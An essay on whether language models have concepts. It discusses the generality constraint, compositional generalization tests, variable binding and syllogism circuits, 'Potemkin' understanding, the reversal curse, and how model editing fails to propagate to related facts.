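Responding to evidence means something different for a language model than for a person. Training changes the model's weights through many examples, which is more like conditioning than like learning a reason. But a single statement in the prompt can change what the model concludes without changing its weights. So a model might draw inferences from its prompt but use something closer to association when it relies on information stored in its weights.

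### Recombining concepts

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a requirement on thought that he called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that Ahab limps and that whales sing can also think that Ahab sings and that whales limp. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as a number being asleep.

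A model's ability to write "Ahab sings" is little evidence that it has the concepts AHAB and SINGS. It should also be able to infer what follows, such as that someone standing near Ahab might hear him. If it can do this for many new combinations of concepts, then its states for AHAB and SINGS probably each make their own contribution to its inferences, as constituents of thought should.

It is hard to find combinations that are new to a model trained on much of the internet, so researchers train small networks on artificial languages and hold back certain combinations for testing. Millière and Buckner describe two kinds of test. In tests of lexical generalization, a familiar word appears in a new place, for example as the object of a sentence when it was only ever the subject in training. Standard transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are nearly perfect on these tests.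 In tests of structural generalization, the sentence has a form that never occurred in training, such as a longer chain of phrases like "on the mat in the room". Transformers failed these tests almost completely in a 2022 study. Later work traced part of the failure to quirks in the test, such as accidental links between a structure and its position in the sentence, and the networks did much better once researchers removed these quirks.

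The lexical tests are closer to what Evans required, because they put the same constituents in new positions. Failing a structural test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a concept. Most people struggle with "the whale that the sailor that the captain hired saw dived" because they run out of memory for the sentence, not because they lack the concept WHALE. A failure would count against a concept if it recurred with that concept across different sentences. If a network could use SINGS only with WHALE, however simple the sentence, it would have a state for singing whales but no separate concept of singing.

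In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small, randomly generated languages, so that it learned to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy and made some of the same mistakes. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations and couldn't handle more repetitions than its training had included. Millière and Buckner note that the disagreement depends on whether the model is compared with an ideal symbolic system or with actual people, who are not perfectly systematic. For attributing concepts, the comparison has to be with actual people, because nobody would have concepts under the ideal standard.

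Language models also show evidence of recombination in their internal processing. To answer questions about a text in which Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, a network has to keep track of who lives where. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found a general way of doing this in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they studied. The network links a person to an attribute by adding matching vectors to its states for each. These vectors still work when researchers move them from one task to another, so they don't seem to depend on which people or cities the text is about.

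A thinker who falls well short of the generality constraint might still represent the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, the central idea of theories of nonconceptual content is that a state can represent something even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to say what. Othello-GPT's states for the discs on the board may be best described as having nonconceptual content, since the model uses them only to choose legal moves.

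### Following a chain of variables

Wu and colleagues watched a network learn a general procedure from scratch. They trained a small transformer, with 37.8 million weights, on 450,000 short programs. Each had 16 lines that gave a letter a value and a last line that asked for the value of one letter. Here is a shortened example:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z gets its value from q, which gets it from b. The chains had up to four steps, and each program also contained lines that didn't affect the answer, like the one for k.

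At first the network learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12 percent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 percent, mostly because it had learned to give the number on the first or second line. This shortcut would give the right answer in the example, though not because of anything about z. Much later in training, accuracy rose to more than 99.9 percent on programs the network hadn't seen.

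To find out how the network did this, the researchers patched in activations from runs in which the chain started with a different number. Patches at the successive places where the chain's letters appeared changed the answer, so the number seemed to be moving along the chain. One attention head carried it over two different steps. Numbers and letters occupied separate subspaces. Swapping only the number's part of an activation had the expected effect 92 percent of the time, and swapping only the letter's part did so 87 percent of the time.

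This is a clear case of a non-content-specific step, because the same procedure works for any letter and any number. It shows that training on prediction can produce more than associations. But the letters have no role outside these programs, so following them isn't enough for having a concept like WHALE. The test programs also had the same length and depth as those in training, so it's unclear how the network would handle a chain of ten steps.

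The network kept using its old shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and used the general procedure only when the shortcut would have failed. A researcher who tested only programs with the answer on the first line would have concluded that the network had only a shortcut.

### Syllogisms and beliefs

That network was trained only on artificial programs. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a general procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 language model trained on ordinary text. They gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and counted it as successful if it assigned a higher probability to C than to B as the next word.

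The model's early layers make B a more likely prediction, because "A are B" has already appeared. An attention head in a later layer detects that B has occurred twice and makes B less likely, while other heads carry C to the end of the sentence. The researchers switched off groups of heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Without this circuit the model did worse, and with only this circuit it did as well as before. The circuit also worked with numbers instead of letters, and with "each A is B" instead of "all A are B".

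With real words, the result depended on whether the premises were true. The circuit alone was enough for arguments like "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." For "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the model still needed the circuit, but the circuit alone did not restore its performance. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing only the subject of the argument, which should not affect whether C or B comes next. This made almost no difference with letters, but with words the model's preference for the right answer fell on average by about three times its original size, because other heads, which seem to carry knowledge about the world, were interfering.

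The circuit is not very general. Of the 15 valid forms of syllogism Kim and colleagues tried, only four met all their conditions, and the model's accuracy on the 15 ranged from 4 to 84 percent. A procedure that only avoids the repeated term would also infer "all A are C" from "All A are B" and "All C are B", which doesn't follow. Because all 15 forms were valid, the tests don't show whether the circuit would make this mistake. The researchers conclude that the model corrects an error and doesn't apply abstract rules of logic.

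Newer models, even small ones, did much better on the original form. Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 2024, chose correctly every time with letters, 99 percent of the time with true premises, and 90 percent of the time with false ones. It also suppressed the repeated term, but at a different position in the text.

People's beliefs interfere with their reasoning too. Many accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", which is invalid but has a true conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on three kinds of problem. On simple questions about what follows from a sentence, both were accurate and the subject matter made little difference. On syllogisms, both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Millière and Buckner add that the models were less confident on the problems that took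 people longer.

These errors look more like a general procedure competing with stored beliefs than like a system with no grasp of ALL. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a mind can have a built-in logical rule that it rarely follows, as long as something else causes the failures. On its own, this defense is too easy, since anyone could claim that a rule exists but is always interrupted. Kim and colleagues' experiment helps because it identifies both the circuit and some of what interferes with it.

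Strict logic may not be the right standard for judging models' inferences. It permits the inference from "whales are mammals" to "whales are mammals or Paris is in Spain", which most people would find odd. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) therefore separates out the problems on which formal logic and everyday judgment disagree, and measures how much more often a model agrees with logic than with everyday judgment on them. A model that always agreed with logic would reason validly, but its OR would have a somewhat different role from the one most speakers give the word.

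### Defining a concept and applying it

Some failures look less human. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognized that the lines didn't rhyme. They named such failures after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

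The paper argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define haikus incorrectly and write them incorrectly, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The paper represents a concept as a function f* that sorts examples into correct and incorrect, and each human misunderstanding as some other function f. A good exam is a small set of questions that only people who have f* will answer correctly. If models can misunderstand in other ways, a model could pass the same exam without having f*.

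The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as SLANT RHYME and SUNK COST FALLACY. The definitions were right 94 percent of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. Separately, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. These are the error rates for four of the models, with the published scores for classification and self-contradiction converted into plain percentages, so that guessing would give 50:

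| Model | Wrong classification | Faulty new example | Faulty edit | Contradicts its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, contradicted itself less often than V3 but was no better at writing examples and was worse at editing them. So a model can be more consistent without applying concepts more correctly. A model that consistently applies a concept wrongly may have a slightly different concept from ours, but if it rejects its own examples, the concept's role in the model is incoherent.

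Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that no human would give this combination of answers. They support this with examples of the errors, not with scores from people who took the same tests, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy still miss cases of it. Some of the tasks also depend on how words sound, which tokens convey poorly. A model that can't detect rhymes might have the concept RHYME but apply it badly, much as a color-blind person can have the concept RED. Poor access to sound doesn't explain the errors in game theory, though. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't show how often current models fail.

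### Facts that don't spread

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported what they called the reversal curse. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed to learn that B is A. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79 percent of the time, but it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son only 33 percent of the time. (The failure concerns statements that identify someone or something. Nobody should infer from "a whale is a mammal" that a mammal is a whale.)

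The model's one-way link between the two names fits what Shea calls a content-specific step, in which a particular input leads to a particular output and nothing follows about the reverse. Such a link is not a grasp of identity. Shea's category is also broader than association, because psychologists usually take associations to work in both directions, and *Non-Inferential Transitions* defends the view that associative links are perfectly symmetric.

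Berglund and colleagues also found that models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. So the models could make the general inference but didn't apply it to what they had stored. People have a milder version of this problem. A student who has learned French words only from French to English may be slow to produce the French, and most people find it hard to recite the alphabet backward.

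Studies of model editing found a similar gap. Researchers can adjust a model's weights to change one stored fact, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Anyone who believed this would also expect to fly to Italy to visit the tower. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested several editing methods on thousands of such changes and their consequences, which they called ripple effects. The methods often changed the fact but not the other facts that should have changed with it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

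If editing one fact in a model doesn't change its answers about what follows from that fact, this is weak evidence against a unified role. The edit may have changed only the link from "Eiffel Tower" to the name of a city, leaving a separately stored fact about France untouched, and a better method might have changed both. When researchers swapped the model's representation of Texas for that of California during a run, the capital it named did change. Still, if a network stores each consequence separately, changing one fact will leave the old consequences in place, and this is a real difference from a thinker who works the consequences out.

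### Better answers without a more unified role

Current models make many fewer mistakes than those of 2023. Millière and Buckner report that the best ones match or surpass people on complex reasoning problems, including competition mathematics that requires a valid proof. Many of these are reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This lets them solve problems that take more steps than one pass through the network allows. It could also help when a model fails to draw inferences from facts it has stored, because writing those facts down puts them in the context, where general inference works best.

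A system's answers can improve even if the concepts inside its network are no more unified. One way to stop beliefs from interfering with syllogisms is to do the logic outside the network. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which a network translates each sentence into logical notation and a theorem prover decides whether the argument is valid. The whole system could then have a reliable role for ALL without the network becoming any more logical.

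Written reasoning can also fail to match the answer. According to Millière and Buckner, whether the steps are valid is sometimes surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right, and some models did better after training on steps that made no sense. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models under pressure to change a correct answer. Sometimes the reasoning went wrong, and sometimes it stayed right but the model gave the wrong answer anyway. Both count as changed answers, but for a role theorist they are different failures, because in the second the model has made the inference but the conclusion doesn't control what it says.

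Models that judge reasoning are also worse at spotting flawed solutions when the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four models, including three trained to grade solutions step by step. They spotted 70 to 94 percent of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 42 to 68 percent of those with right answers. This resembles people's tendency to accept bad arguments for things they believe. The models usually caught circular arguments but usually failed to notice when a step was missing.

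### How much disunity a concept can bear

The usual reply to evidence like this is that people are inconsistent too. That is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect logic or complete generality, but it doesn't show that a person or machine can have a concept however inconsistent its inferences are. If that were so, even Block's lookup machine could have the concept MAMMAL.

Counting errors can't settle where the limit is, because two networks could make equally many errors for different reasons. One might have a single state for MAMMAL, which its stored beliefs sometimes override, while the other has only separate shortcuts. On a causal theory of roles, the first network has the concept, although it uses the concept unreliably, and the second lacks it even when its answers are right.

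In an intermediate case, a model might have one state that it uses to define haiku and another that it uses to write them, with few connections between the two. People once similarly had separate concepts of Venus, as the morning star and as the evening star, and each supported many good inferences. It would be equally misleading to say that the model has no concept of a haiku or that it has ours. Theorists who think roles can be similar to different degrees can say that it has two partial concepts.

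In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught models invented concepts by giving new names to real ones, such as dogs, and training the models on facts about them. For each concept, they picked out a part of the network that preserved at least 70 percent of the full network's performance on all the facts together. Finding such a part doesn't show that the concept has a unified role, because the researchers kept adding connections until they reached the threshold.

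Yao and colleagues' results on learning are more informative. Models that first learned which concepts are kinds of which then did 64 percent better at learning synonyms and antonyms. If each fact were stored separately, learning one type of knowledge should have helped much less with another, although the models may partly have benefited from becoming familiar with the new names. Similar concepts also interfered with each other. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right completions an average probability of 0.78 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, and 0.89 alongside the 100 least similar. These findings suggest that related concepts share some of the network's mechanisms, as a role theorist would hope, but also that the network has difficulty distinguishing them.

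A model's errors resemble those of a person who partly understands a concept only if the errors have a common source. When someone who thought the middle line of a haiku had eight syllables learns that it has seven, their definitions, judgments and poems should all improve. If a network's mistakes about haiku also had a common source, correcting one state would remove them all. But if each mistake needed its own correction, the network's uses of the word "haiku" would have little else in common.
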